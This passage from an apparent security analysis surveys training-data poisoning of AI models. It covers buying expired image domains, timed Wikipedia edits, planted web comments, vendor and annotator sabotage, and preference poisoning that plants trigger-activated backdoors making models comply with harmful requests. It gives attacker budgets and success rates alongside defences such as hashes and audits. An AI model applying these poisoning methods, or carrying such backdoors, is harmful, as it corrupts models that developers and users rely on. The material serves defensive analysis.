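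The attack only affects developers who download the images after the attacker buys the domain. To see whether anyone was still downloading them, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset, returned an error message instead of images, and logged the requests. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the addresses they controlled, including some on all six domains. Even so, they found more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

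They also tested whether an attacker could succeed by controlling only the pictures, since earlier attacks had changed the captions too. Working on a private copy of LAION-400M, they chose ten categories, such as apples, and one unrelated picture for each. For each category, they replaced 1,000 images whose captions mentioned it, or 0.00025% of the dataset, with the unrelated picture. Buying the domains for all ten categories would have cost at most $1,000. The trained model assigned 60% of the chosen pictures to the attacker's category. A similar attack made an image generator's safety filter classify 90% of the chosen harmless pictures as unsafe.

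The researchers checked two datasets for signs that someone had already done this, looking for domains that had changed owner and now served different images. They found one, which belonged to a domain reseller that answered every request with an advertisement.

### Sites copied at predictable times

Wikipedia forbids crawlers to copy its live site, so developers train on the complete copies it publishes. At the time of the study, it published these twice a month for the English edition. In *frontrunning poisoning*, an attacker makes a false edit just before the copying program reaches an article. Volunteers usually undo vandalism on the live site within minutes, but the false edit stays in that copy permanently.

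The copying program worked through the articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace, so Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach an article. They combined these predictions with 18 months of records showing how quickly editors reversed changes. Without making any edits, they estimated that well-timed edits could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. Limits on editing and blocked accounts would probably keep a real attacker far below that figure, but an attacker who needs a few hundred documents would need only a small fraction of it.

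Of 35 other Wikipedia language editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, with estimates of up to 25.3%. This is mainly because a smaller encyclopedia takes less time to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict. Multilingual datasets also tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia than English ones do.

### What dataset maintainers changed

The researchers proposed that curators defend against split-view poisoning by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, so that downloaders can discard any image that has changed. By the 2024 version of the paper, curators had published hashes for six datasets, including LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the tool that made about three quarters of the requests their domains received. The check was optional, and three large datasets released after the paper first appeared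 had no hashes.

Curators had a reason to hesitate before requiring exact hash matches. Of the 3.3 million images listed in Conceptual Captions, a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. Requiring exact matches would have excluded about 60% of the available images, most of which had probably changed for harmless reasons, such as a website resizing or compressing them. Carlini and colleagues report that LAION-400M's hashes were optional because "many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one". A looser hash that tolerates small changes would keep more images, but an attacker can design an image to match it.

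For Wikipedia, they suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each copy back for a day and applying the corrections trusted editors make in the meantime. They estimated that waiting a day would catch about 90% of the edits that editors eventually reverse, compared with 50% after five minutes. They sent both proposals to Wikipedia but don't report that it adopted either.

### From a comment box to a training set

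Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open pretraining dataset. Nearly all the rest comes from Common Crawl, and most of those pages are on sites that an attacker can neither buy nor edit. Some of them do let visitors comment, though. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, a July 2026 paper by Graf and colleagues, estimates how often a planted comment would end up in training data. The method, called HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities:

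1. **The page accepts outside text.** In a sample of 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl release of late 2025, 3.4% had comments.
2. **The comment survives conversion to plain text.** The researchers replaced real comments in saved pages with test comments and ran a text extractor that Dolma 3's developers had used. It kept 71.9% of them.
3. **The page passes the filters.** Rules on matters such as length, repetition and blocked sites let through 28.8% of the pages with comments. A language filter passed 40.4% of those, and a quality filter passed 47.1% of what remained. Multiplied together, these rates give 5.5%.

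The chance that a comment attempted on a random page reaches the training set is therefore 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%.

The filters evaluate each page as a whole, so a short comment has little influence. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with planted ones, at 5.5%. Graf and colleagues had a language model reword the comments over several rounds to get more of them through, but survival did not rise significantly. They point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. That comparison assumes an attacker who comments on every page with a comment section, so it is less alarming than it sounds.

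### How many comments an attacker would need

With a success probability of 0.00134 per page, an attacker would have to try about 186,000 random pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the training set. Since 96.6% of random pages have nowhere to post a comment, the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments.

Automated software could do that, but the calculation leaves out some obstacles. In a separate count, only 23% of pages with comments accepted posts from people without an account, so an attacker who didn't want to create accounts would have to look through about 820,000 random pages. For ethical reasons, Graf and colleagues posted only to their own test websites, so they didn't measure how many comments moderators and spam filters would remove. The crawler also has to return to the page after the comment appears.

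The figure of 250 is less reliable here because it comes from experiments by Souly and colleagues, who used documents averaging 1,680 tokens to teach models to produce gibberish after a trigger. The comments in the HALFLIFE tests averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, so 250 of them contain about 12,500 tokens instead of 420,000. If the attack depends on the total amount of poisoned text, the attacker must get 8,400 comments into the training set, which means posting about 212,000. If it depends on the number of separate examples containing the trigger, 250 short comments might be enough, but nobody has tested this.

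The calculation also combines figures for two kinds of poison. The survival rates are for fluent questions and answers, but the 250 documents contained random tokens, which a quality filter might remove more often.

Some developers have a language model rephrase web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of poison in pages that had passed all the filters, then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each page one paragraph at a time. Random characters meant to teach a model to produce gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents. A planted opinion, that one company's products are better than another's, survived in 65.3%. In documents meant to teach a model to give harmful answers when it sees a trigger, the harmful content survived in 70% but the trigger in only 6.7%. Rewriting is therefore much better at removing backdoors that rely on odd strings than at removing false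 claims. A trigger made of ordinary words, such as a company's name, might survive more often than an odd string, but these tests didn't include one.

The table applies the measured survival rates to different assumptions about what the attacker needs. The last row assumes that gibberish passes the earlier filters as easily as fluent text, which is generous to the attacker.

| What has to reach the training set | Comments posted | Random pages tried |
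|---|---|---|
| 250 short comments | 6,300 | 186,000 |
| 250 short comments, using only pages that need no account | 6,300 | 820,000 |
| 420,000 tokens in short comments | 212,000 | 6.2 million |
| 250 planted opinions, after rewriting | 9,700 | 285,000 |
| 250 comments with gibberish, after rewriting | 527,000 | 15.5 million |

### Why advertisements don't get in

Advertising may not be an easier route, even though anyone can pay to put words on thousands of websites. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. Common Crawl saves a page as the server sends it, before a browser runs any code, and at that point 92.9% of the slots were empty placeholders.

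The researchers then visited 10,000 pages with a crawler that runs each page's code and waits for the advertisements to load. About three quarters of the slots now held an advertisement, but it was inside a frame from another website, which the browser keeps separate from the page's own text. A few slots had readable text, but none of it came from an advertiser. These results apply to advertisements that networks place automatically. The study did not cover sponsored articles, which a site publishes alongside its own articles. A text extractor would have no obvious reason to remove them.

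### What planted comments did to models

Graf and colleagues also trained models on planted opinions, using three pairs of companies, such as Citroën and Renault. For each pair, they wrote 60 questions with answers that favoured one company, put 40 of them into the pretraining data many times, and kept the other 20 for testing. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to the answer favouring the attacker's company than to the same answer with the names swapped. An unbiased model would score about 50%, and the clean models scored between 51% and 57%.

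They trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each on about 40 tokens per parameter. They then fine-tuned the models on clean chat and safety examples. The table shows the increase, in percentage points, over a clean model of the same size at the lowest and highest poison rates, measured as a share of tokens. The second column converts the lowest rate into a number of 50-token comments.

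| Parameters | Comments at 0.001% | After pretraining, 0.001% | After pretraining, 0.1% | After fine-tuning, 0.001% | After fine-tuning, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 520 | 3.0 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 1,200 | 4.7 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 2,100 | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 5,700 | 11.1 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 10,400 | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

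After pretraining, the largest model preferred the attacker's company in 71.5% of cases at the higher rate, compared with 52.5% for the clean model. Fine-tuning removed most of this shift. About a seventh of it remained in the largest model, while two fifths of the shift in the smallest model remained. With only 20 test questions per pair of companies, a remaining difference of two or three percentage points could easily be due to chance.

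At the lower poisoning rate, the shift after pretraining grew with model size, although the poisoned share of the data stayed the same. The larger models had also seen up to 20 times as many poisoned comments, which fits the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters for opinions as it does for backdoors. The result doesn't prove this, because larger models may learn more from each example.

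The shift faded with fine-tuning, but in Hu and colleagues' terminal agents, clean fine-tuning made a pretraining backdoor far more active. One possible reason is that ordinary chat examples give a model plenty of practice in comparing things fairly, whereas clean examples almost never include a backdoor's trigger. Removing the labels that marked a question and its answer in the poison hardly changed the shift after pretraining, but no measurable shift remained in the largest model after fine-tuning.

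None of these models trained on a dose close to 250 comments. The smallest dose for the smallest model was about 520 comments, and it moved the score by three points. The dose that moved the largest model's score by 11 points was about 10,400 comments. At HALFLIFE's survival rates, an attacker would have to post about 260,000 comments for that many to survive.

### False medical text

A shift of a few points could matter more in medical advice than in a choice between car makers. Alber and colleagues examined this in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study. According to NYU Langone, the New York hospital system where the team works, they simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular public dataset for training language models, by adding AI-written medical misinformation. Poisoning as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly raised the risk of medical harm.

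*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a later review, reports a 4.8% increase in harmful completions, which could mean percentage points or a relative rise. Scores on standard medical benchmarks did not change, so a hospital that used them to compare the poisoned model with a clean one would have had no reason to prefer the clean one.

The team also built a check that compares medical statements in the models' answers with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content. About four in five of its warnings were correct, judging by the accuracy figures in the review. A provider can't weaken the check by poisoning the training data, because the check doesn't depend on that data. However, it can only recognise errors on subjects that the database covers.

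Carew, reviewing the study for JournalFeed, considers its use of a single training dataset a significant limitation. Another limitation for web data is that the researchers put the false articles into the dataset themselves. They did show that someone can hide a fake article in a page's code, where visitors won't see it but a crawler may still collect it. One example was an invented study about brain surgery without anaesthesia. Someone who checks a suspicious website in an ordinary browser could miss such text.

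The larger the dataset, the harder it is to reach 0.001%. For JoyAI-LLM Flash's 20.7 trillion tokens, an attacker would need 207 million poisoned tokens. An attacker limited to short comments would need more than four million of them in the dataset and, at HALFLIFE's rates, would have to post about 105 million to get that many in. Someone who owns websites could publish long articles instead. If an attack's success depends more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data, even the commenter might need far fewer.

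### Organised attempts in 2026

Several groups now openly try to poison AI systems. Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026, asks website owners to add links that lead AI crawlers to pages of corrupted data. Futurism describes the aim as sabotaging AI models and repeats a claim, made by a source to The Register, that the members work for major US AI companies. Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026) presents the project partly as an effort to draw attention to the models' vulnerability. SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* reports that the project was inspired by research showing that data poisoning is practical.

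A weakness of the plan is that if many sites link to the same collection of pages, a developer who finds one link can block the collection. It is unknown how many sites have joined or how much of the material has passed developers' filters.

Artists can use a similar tool, Nightshade, to subtly alter their pictures before posting them, so that AI systems trained on the pictures learn the wrong things. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* covers both kinds of protest and notes that a commercial model is much harder to poison than a web page because companies filter and review their data.

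In the movement's best-known success, DuckDuckGo's AI search summary for a while repeated as fact an absurd story that Donald Trump had died of rabies on June 7. Members of a Reddit group about AI poisoning had posted the story. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that the group attracted 46,000 followers between January and August. Benchmark.pl's *AI dało się nabrać. Fake z Reddita "uśmiercił" Trumpa* (2026) had reported the case by July 6. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because its posts were clearly satire.

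A search summary normally works from pages it retrieves when somebody asks a question, although AdNews writes that the language model "absorbed" the story. The false answer appeared within a month and then went away, and a change in the search results explains this more easily than two rounds of training. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a quicker case. A journalist spent 20 minutes writing a web page that named him the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters, and leading chatbots were repeating it in less than 24 hours. A day is far too short for a company to collect the page, train a large model on it and release the result, so this case probably did not involve training data either, despite the title.

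Companies also plant text on the open web for profit. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reports that sellers of peptides flooded a forum for "biohackers" with posts meant to influence AI search answers. The sellers wanted to change the answers customers get now, so this isn't data poisoning in the strict sense. But the posts may stay online, and a crawler could later collect them for a training set. An analyst who finds such a campaign has evidence that outsiders can and do write to that source, but not that any released model has learned from the posts. The developer could investigate that by searching its training data for them.

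### Signals in a web-data pipeline

A dataset distributed as a list of web addresses is the easiest sign of exposure to find. On a data-flow diagram, "LAION-400M" might be a single box with a single arrow, but its images came from 5.6 million domains, and the owner of each is a provider. The analyst should ask when the curator made the list, when the developer downloaded the images, and whether anything compared the two versions. Hashes in the list reveal a changed image only if they were computed from the image itself and the download script checks them. LAION-5B once came with hashes that covered only the address and the caption, so they would still have matched after someone replaced the picture. Two older face datasets included image hashes, but Carlini and colleagues examined six popular download scripts for each dataset and found only one per dataset that could check them.

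Smaller datasets drawn from a larger one can inherit the problem. LAION-Aesthetics, for example, consists almost entirely of images from one part of LAION-5B. A developer who downloads such a subset from its listed URLs still depends on the owners of the websites that host the images, even if the curator chose every image carefully.

For text, the analyst should estimate how much of the crawl comes from pages where anyone can post without an account. A sample of a few thousand pages is enough for a reasonable estimate. WordPress, a popular publishing system, appeared on 85% of the pages with comments that Graf and colleagues found, so even a simple detector would cover most of these pages. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages with open forms. They also suggest comparing copies of a page from different crawls and treating newly added comments as a higher risk, which requires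 the developer to keep the older crawl.

A published copying schedule is a warning sign for any site that the public can edit. If the pipeline simply trains on the newest copy, a false edit has to last only until the page is copied. The developer can reduce this risk without waiting for the site to change its procedure. Wikipedia, for example, publishes every edit with its exact time, so a developer can take a copy that is a few weeks old, check which passages editors have since reversed, and remove them before training.

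The last signal is in the text extractor. Many extractors turn a page into one continuous piece of text, where the article and the comments below it look the same. A reviewer can test this by saving a page with comments, replacing one comment with a harmless marker sentence, and running the page through the developer's own extractor and filters. If the sentence comes out with no label showing that a visitor wrote it, later filters can't treat it differently from the article.

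## Data bought, labelled or downloaded from third parties

A dishonest worker paid by a data vendor to write training examples is much more likely to get poisoned text into the training data than someone who posts comments on web pages. The worker has to get hired first, but the developer that ordered the examples intends to use nearly all of them. A web comment has to get past a text extractor and several filters.

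### From a job advertisement to a training set

*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 凤凰网, 2026) describes the experience of a writer under the pseudonym Katya. She answered a LinkedIn advertisement from Crossing Hurdles, and the link took her to Mercor, which sells training data to AI developers. After an interview with an AI system, she signed a contract, agreed to a background check and monitoring software, and joined several hundred people on a project. They wrote questions that a chatbot's users might ask, an ideal answer to each, and detailed criteria for judging answers. Other workers then reviewed the results. Managers called the developer "the client", so Katya never learned whose model she was training.

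Mercor cancelled the project within days and soon offered her another, rating chatbot conversations. The induction session began 45 minutes after she was due to sign the contract. A vendor that staffs projects this quickly may know little about the people working on them.

Large technology companies also use intermediaries for this work. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, quotes a report that thousands of people rate Google's AI products through GlobalLogic, which is owned by Hitachi. The American union CWA interviewed a rater who works on Google products for another vendor, Telus. In *This is Capitalism*, Luciana describes similar work for Apple at outsourcing companies in Spain.

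Some of the data vendors sell was not created for training. 新浪网's *AI训练转向聊天记录、电子邮件等真实工作数据，报价高达数十万美元* (2026) reports that Mercor was looking for start-ups that had closed or changed owners, and offering up to hundreds of thousands of dollars for their internal data, including code, Slack chats, emails and recordings of Zoom meetings. Everyone who wrote those messages is a provider, including outsiders who emailed the start-up. Most of them had no reason to expect that a model would be trained on their words, but the founder who prepares the files for sale knows this and can edit them first.

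A public dataset has a similar chain with less paperwork. Somebody uploads it to a host such as Hugging Face, often after combining datasets that other people made. The uploader can change the files later, and so can anyone who steals the uploader's password or breaks into the host.

The table shows what each party can change and where a developer would normally find its name.

| Party | What it can change | Where its name usually appears |
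|---|---|---|
| Dataset host | Any file it stores | The data-flow diagram or the download script |
| Uploader of a public dataset | The whole dataset, even after the developer has reviewed it | The dataset's page |
| Vendor | Every example and mark it delivers, and the results of its own quality checks | The contract and the diagram |
| Subcontractor | Everything its workers produce | The vendor's records |
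| Annotator or reviewer | Their own work, and for reviewers also the work they correct | The vendor's or subcontractor's records |
| Author of bought documents | Whatever they wrote before the sale | The documents, if at all |

A diagram with one box labelled "vendor" therefore leaves out most of the people who write the data. Crossing Hurdles is a slightly different case because, as a recruiter, it may never handle the examples itself, but it still influences who writes them.

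### How examples and preference marks change a model

Fine-tuning uses next-token prediction again, usually on question-and-answer pairs. It adjusts the model to reduce −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x. Training on a poisoned answer therefore makes the model more likely to give that answer to the same question, and often to similar ones.

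Preference data work by comparison. A reward model r gives each answer a score, and the difference between two scores becomes a predicted probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the scores are equal, the prediction is 50%. If A scores two points higher, it is 88%. Training then moves the scores towards whichever answer the annotator marked, and it moves them more when the mark contradicts the prediction. In the 88% case, an honest mark for A pushes with a strength of only 0.12, because the reward model already scored A higher. A false mark for B pushes with a strength of 0.88, more than seven times as hard. Enough honest marks on similar pairs can outweigh it.

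A common way to train an assistant against a reward model is PPO (proximal policy optimisation), in which the assistant itself writes the answers that the reward model scores. A penalty keeps the assistant from drifting too far from the fine-tuned model.

What a poisoner can do depends partly on whether the developer uses a reward model or DPO, which skips it. Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Alignment Illusion*, a study of image generators, that a poisoned reward can't reinforce behaviour that the model never produces. DPO doesn't have this limitation, because the dataset supplies the preferred answers.

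The criteria that Katya's group wrote could give providers another way to poison a model. If software grades a model's answers against these criteria, one bad criterion can affect every graded answer. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, argue that group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is essentially immune to poisoned preferences because fixed rules score the answers. However, Duan and colleagues poisoned a version of GRPO that used a learned reward model. The protection evidently depends on where the scores come from, so a vendor that writes the scoring rules also counts as a training-data provider. Neither group tested poisoned criteria.

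Vendors supply far fewer examples than the web does. Sanderson and colleagues fine-tuned on 24,500 examples, and Duan and colleagues used about 44,900 preference labels. But these examples look like the questions users will ask, and little training follows that could correct them. A vendor's poisoned examples can also use the format of a real request. The backdoor in Hu and colleagues' terminal agents had little effect until the agents learned that format in fine-tuning.

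By 2023, researchers had demonstrated attacks through both fine-tuning data and preference data. Wan and colleagues planted backdoors through fine-tuning data, and these almost always worked even though less than 1% of the data was poisoned. Rando and Tramèr poisoned preference data so that a trigger made the model give harmful answers. Pathmanathan and colleagues later found that DPO was easier to poison than PPO. Each of these studies looked at only one of the several training stages that a real assistant goes through.

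### When one attacker can poison two stages

Sanderson and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker poisons fine-tuning, preference training or both. They used Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion. The fine-tuning set combined 20,000 ordinary instructions with 4,500 harmful requests paired with refusals. The poisoned examples added a trigger phrase after the harmful request and replaced the refusal with a compliant answer.

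The researchers give the fine-tuning poison rate as a share of the refusal examples alone, so a rate of 2% is 90 examples, or 0.37% of the whole set. Those 90 examples were enough to make the models comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that carried the trigger, while they still refused nearly all harmful requests without it.

They then trained the models on a public set of preference pairs about harmlessness. With clean pairs, both DPO and PPO reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero at every model size. Duan and colleagues saw a similar weakening in an image generator. Even a developer who somehow had the right trigger could test the finished model and conclude that the backdoor was gone.

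The result changed when the researchers also swapped the better and worse answers in some preference pairs and added the trigger to those pairs' prompts. The table shows attack success on the 1.7-billion-parameter model after DPO.

| Poisoned share of refusal examples | Poisoned share of preference pairs | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0% | 2% | 100% |
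| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues call this the "single-attacker illusion", because attacks that look negligible one at a time succeed together. The name fits fine-tuning poison, which had no effect on its own after clean DPO, better than preference poison, which gave an attacker 92.8% success on its own with 1.5% of the pairs. A combined "budget" of 1.5% adds a share of 4,500 refusals to a share of a different dataset, so equal percentages don't represent equal numbers of examples or equal work.

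With PPO, the two kinds of poison depended on each other. Poisoning 5% of the preference pairs achieved almost nothing on its own, but combining it with 2% poison in the refusal examples brought the backdoor back in the three larger models, though not in the smallest. This is probably because, after clean fine-tuning, the assistant hardly ever gives the harmful answers that the poisoned reward model would score highly, and poisoned fine-tuning supplies them.

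When clean DPO came between poisoned fine-tuning and poisoned PPO, the PPO poison could no longer revive the backdoor in the Llama model. But a backdoor planted during DPO survived into PPO.

They also simulated two attackers who didn't know about each other and used different triggers. In the DPO pipeline, each trigger still had some effect, but the preference attacker's was much stronger and dominated when a prompt contained both. In the PPO pipeline, the fine-tuning attacker's trigger had no measurable effect and the preference attacker's had very little. The strong combined attacks need a shared trigger, which requires either one attacker with access to both datasets or two who cooperate. A vendor that sells a developer both fine-tuning examples and preference marks has that access by contract.

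Clean preference training won't necessarily disable other backdoors. The preference pairs in this study taught the model to refuse harmful requests, the same behaviour the backdoor undid. In Hu and colleagues' agents, clean DPO on safety examples left a backdoor for running malicious commands almost intact.

### Changing preferences without a trigger

A provider who wants to shift a model's preferences in general could need much more poison. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) analyses a simplified form of DPO for an attacker who can only reverse existing marks. Each reversal changes the training signal by a limited amount, so the minimum number of reversals grows with the strength of the signal the attacker must cancel to reach the desired model. The paper also cites a result by Nika and colleagues, who showed that an attacker adding false pairs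 needs a number proportional to the size of the clean dataset.

This needn't contradict the nearly constant number of poisoned examples that Souly and colleagues found for backdoors. The theory covers attackers who want to replace a model's behaviour with a particular alternative, in which case every honest preference pair can help counteract the poisoned ones. Adding clean preference data from other providers may therefore protect better against a broad shift in behaviour than against a backdoor, although the theory uses a much simpler model than a chatbot.

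### Why some tasks are easier to poison

In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) studied an attack on a scale that a data vendor could carry out, in which an ordinary task serves as the trigger. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 clean examples from 20 tasks and ten poisoned examples of another task. The poisoned answers mentioned something the attacker had chosen, such as a country. They counted the attack as successful on a test question if the model's answer also mentioned it.

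| Poisoned task | Average length of the input | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Write a poem from a title | 3 words | 38.8% |
| Expand a summary of an event into a story | 35 words | 22.0% |
| Write a story that includes given facts | 56 words | 12.3% |

Success was lower where the input gave more detail about what to write, but with only three tasks, the effect of input length can't be separated from that of the tasks' other differences. Success also fell as answers got longer, from about 34% at 100 words to 11% at 1,000 words in one version of the poem attack. An analyst with limited time might therefore begin with short, open-ended tasks such as product descriptions.

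Averages understate the worst case. On the poem task, 11 of the 12 models exceeded 70% under the version of the attack that worked best on them, and the highest reached 91.5%. On a project like Katya's, at four hours per example, ten examples would take one person a week.

Although the poison rate was only 1%, the attacker supplied all the fine-tuning examples for the poisoned task, because none of the 1,000 clean examples belonged to it. This setup favoured the attacker. It is realistic when a developer hires one vendor for legal questions and another for poetry, but the result is weaker evidence about tasks that several providers cover. An analyst should calculate each provider's share of every task as well as its share of the whole dataset.

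Ordinary tests would probably have missed the poison. The attacker's chosen content appeared in an average of 0.47% of answers on unrelated tasks, though it reached 6.6% in the worst case. Scores on three standard benchmarks changed by an average of one percentage point. Searching the training data for suspicious output might also fail. When the poisoned answers contained seven different years, the models learned to mention years of a certain kind and produced an average of 39, most of which had never appeared in the poison.

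Success also depended heavily on the training method. It averaged 43.1% with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters, and 4.7% when all the parameters were trained. Sun and colleagues think LoRA concentrates the poison's influence. However, they also used a learning rate ten times as high for LoRA, and Souly and colleagues found that lowering the rate alone can more than quadruple the number of poisoned examples an attack needs. The experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from LoRA itself and how much from the learning rate.

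### How developers of image models obtain preferences

Preference data used to matter mainly for chatbots. Duan and colleagues surveyed 14 image generators released since mid-2023 and could tell for ten of them whether the developers had trained on human preferences. Developers reported no such training for the five released up to May 2025, but did report it for all five released from August 2025 onwards, including models from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent.

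Developers get preference labels from crowdsourcing companies, which collect them from large numbers of people. To catch careless workers, the platforms insert questions with known answers and give each person a trust score. Some developers use AI judges instead of workers. Developers then filter the data for image pairs with a clear winner and good text, and for variety across the whole set.

These checks mostly look for bad annotators, but Duan and colleagues designed an attack that works even when annotators are honest. The attacker submits pairs of images for annotators to compare. The better-looking image in each pair has been slightly altered so that its internal features resemble those of a concept the attacker has chosen, much as in the cat and dog attack on classifiers. Honest annotators choose that image, and the reward model learns to favour the attacker's concept. With 2% of the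 pairs poisoned, about 900 in a dataset of this size, the reward models preferred images showing the concept in 88% to 100% of test pairs, compared with 8% to 56% for clean reward models.

The attacker must know which openly published image encoder the reward model uses and must get images into the marking queue. Duan and colleagues assume this access and say they can't verify it. They didn't test whether AI judges would choose the altered images.

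The attack means an analyst has two providers to consider under "annotation company", the image supplier and the annotators. The image supplier can poison the data even if every annotator is honest, and having more people annotate each pair would only confirm the attacker's preferred answer.

### What has gone wrong at data vendors

The best-documented failures at vendors and hosts involve theft. In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects software to AI services, and Mercor was one of the companies affected. According to court filings and the hackers' own claims, reported in The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), the hackers took about four terabytes of data, including source code, a user database and recordings of job interviews. They may also have learned how Mercor's customers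 select and label data. Meta paused its work with Mercor, while OpenAI investigated and continued its projects.

The malicious library collected passwords for cloud storage and databases. These can let an intruder change files as well as copy them, but the published accounts don't mention any altered training data. A customer who wanted to rule out tampering would need copies or hashes of the data from before the breach, stored somewhere Mercor's passwords didn't give access to.

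In the Wall Street Journal article *USA*, Bindley (2026) counted at least seven class actions against Mercor by late April. One allegation was that Mercor had trained customers' models on material that may belong to other companies. Mercor disputes the claims. If that allegation is true, Mercor failed to control where data came from, which is different from poisoning. In an earlier dispute, Scale AI alleged that a former executive took more than 100 confidential documents to Mercor (Axios, *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor*, 2025).

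Hugging Face investigated whether anyone had changed its data after an intrusion in July 2026, which Fortune (2026) reports involved OpenAI's models. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the intruders reached some internal datasets and several service credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with public datasets or models.

Poor work is common, though most of it isn't an attack. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which can involve more than ten thousand people. Vendors had fired several workers for submitting AI-written work, and one contractor said this happened "all the time". When it does, the developer receives text from a model it didn't choose. Reviewers, who are also contractors, are told that AI-detection software is unreliable and that they can't use it,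 so they look for repetitive wording, odd punctuation and suspiciously quick work. Mercor told Cox that it prohibits the practice and removes anyone it catches.

Cox also interviewed someone who had rated answers for various AI companies and sometimes deliberately chose the worst one to sabotage training. If the account is true, this was an attempt at data poisoning by an individual provider. The worker doubted that it made much difference, since hundreds of others were rating too. Choosing bad answers on every subject is fairly easy to catch with known-answer questions, but a rater who falsified ratings on only one subject could pass nearly all of them.

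There appears to be no public case of a vendor, as a company, deliberately poisoning a customer's training data. Vendors have a commercial reason not to, but the lack of public cases is only mildly reassuring, because a customer might not notice a successful backdoor, and one that did could prefer to settle privately.

### Signals in a third-party dataset

An analyst should look for unnamed subcontractors, because a contract may permit subcontracting without requiring the vendor to say who does the work. A quick test is to pick twenty delivered examples at random and ask the vendor who wrote and reviewed each one and which company employed them. The vendor can give codes instead of workers' names. If the vendor can't answer, the developer won't be able to remove one dishonest worker's examples later without discarding many others.

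Getting training data and test data from the same vendor is also a warning sign. Suppose a bank buys 5,000 training examples and 500 test questions for its chatbot from one vendor, and an employee of the vendor wants the chatbot to recommend a particular savings account. That employee can write an answer key that marks the recommendation as correct. Even an honest vendor may repeat its workers' mistakes in both sets. The bank could ask its own staff to write a few hundred test questions about products where someone could profit from a biased answer. These would reveal an open preference for the account, though probably not a backdoor.

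The same concern applies to a vendor that checks its own work. Known-answer questions that the vendor writes can check its annotators but not the vendor itself. To check the vendor, the developer can secretly include some known-answer questions of its own.

For preference labels, the analyst should find out how many people judge each pair. If only one person does, a group of colluding annotators who do 5% of the work decides 5% of the labels. If three people chosen at random judge each pair and the majority wins, the group controls the result only when it holds at least two of the three places, which happens for about 0.7% of pairs (3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³). A single dishonest vote can still decide the result when the honest annotators disagree.

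Having three annotators judge each pair costs more than having one, and it protects only against the annotators themselves. A vendor that delivers only the majority result could have changed it, so the developer should ask for each annotator's judgements and have a second vendor judge a sample of the same pairs.

The download script for a public dataset often shows whether the data could change after the developer reviews it. If the script requests the dataset by name alone, it normally gets the version the uploader published most recently, so a developer who reviewed the March version may have trained on the June one. Hosts such as Hugging Face keep earlier versions, and a script can request a particular one by its identifier. Keeping a private copy of the reviewed files also protects against changes at the host. Neither measure removes poison that was already there, and if the dataset is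 a list of web addresses, the images at those addresses can still change even when the script requests a fixed version of the list.

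## Data from users, agents and other models

Some developers train on data that their own systems produce, such as a chatbot's saved conversations, the actions of an AI agent, or text that another model wrote. Outsiders often determine what this data contains, but a data-flow diagram may label it "internal" because the developer's software created it and the developer's servers store it.

### From a rating to the next model

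Suppose a customer asks a chatbot about dimmer switches and presses thumbs-up on the answer. The product saves the question, the answer and the rating. Later, a program selects some of these records for training. The rating can serve as preference data or as a score in reinforcement learning, where training makes the model's highly scored answers more likely. A correction has a more direct effect, because if the customer rewrites the answer and the developer fine-tunes on the new version, the model is trained on text the customer wrote.

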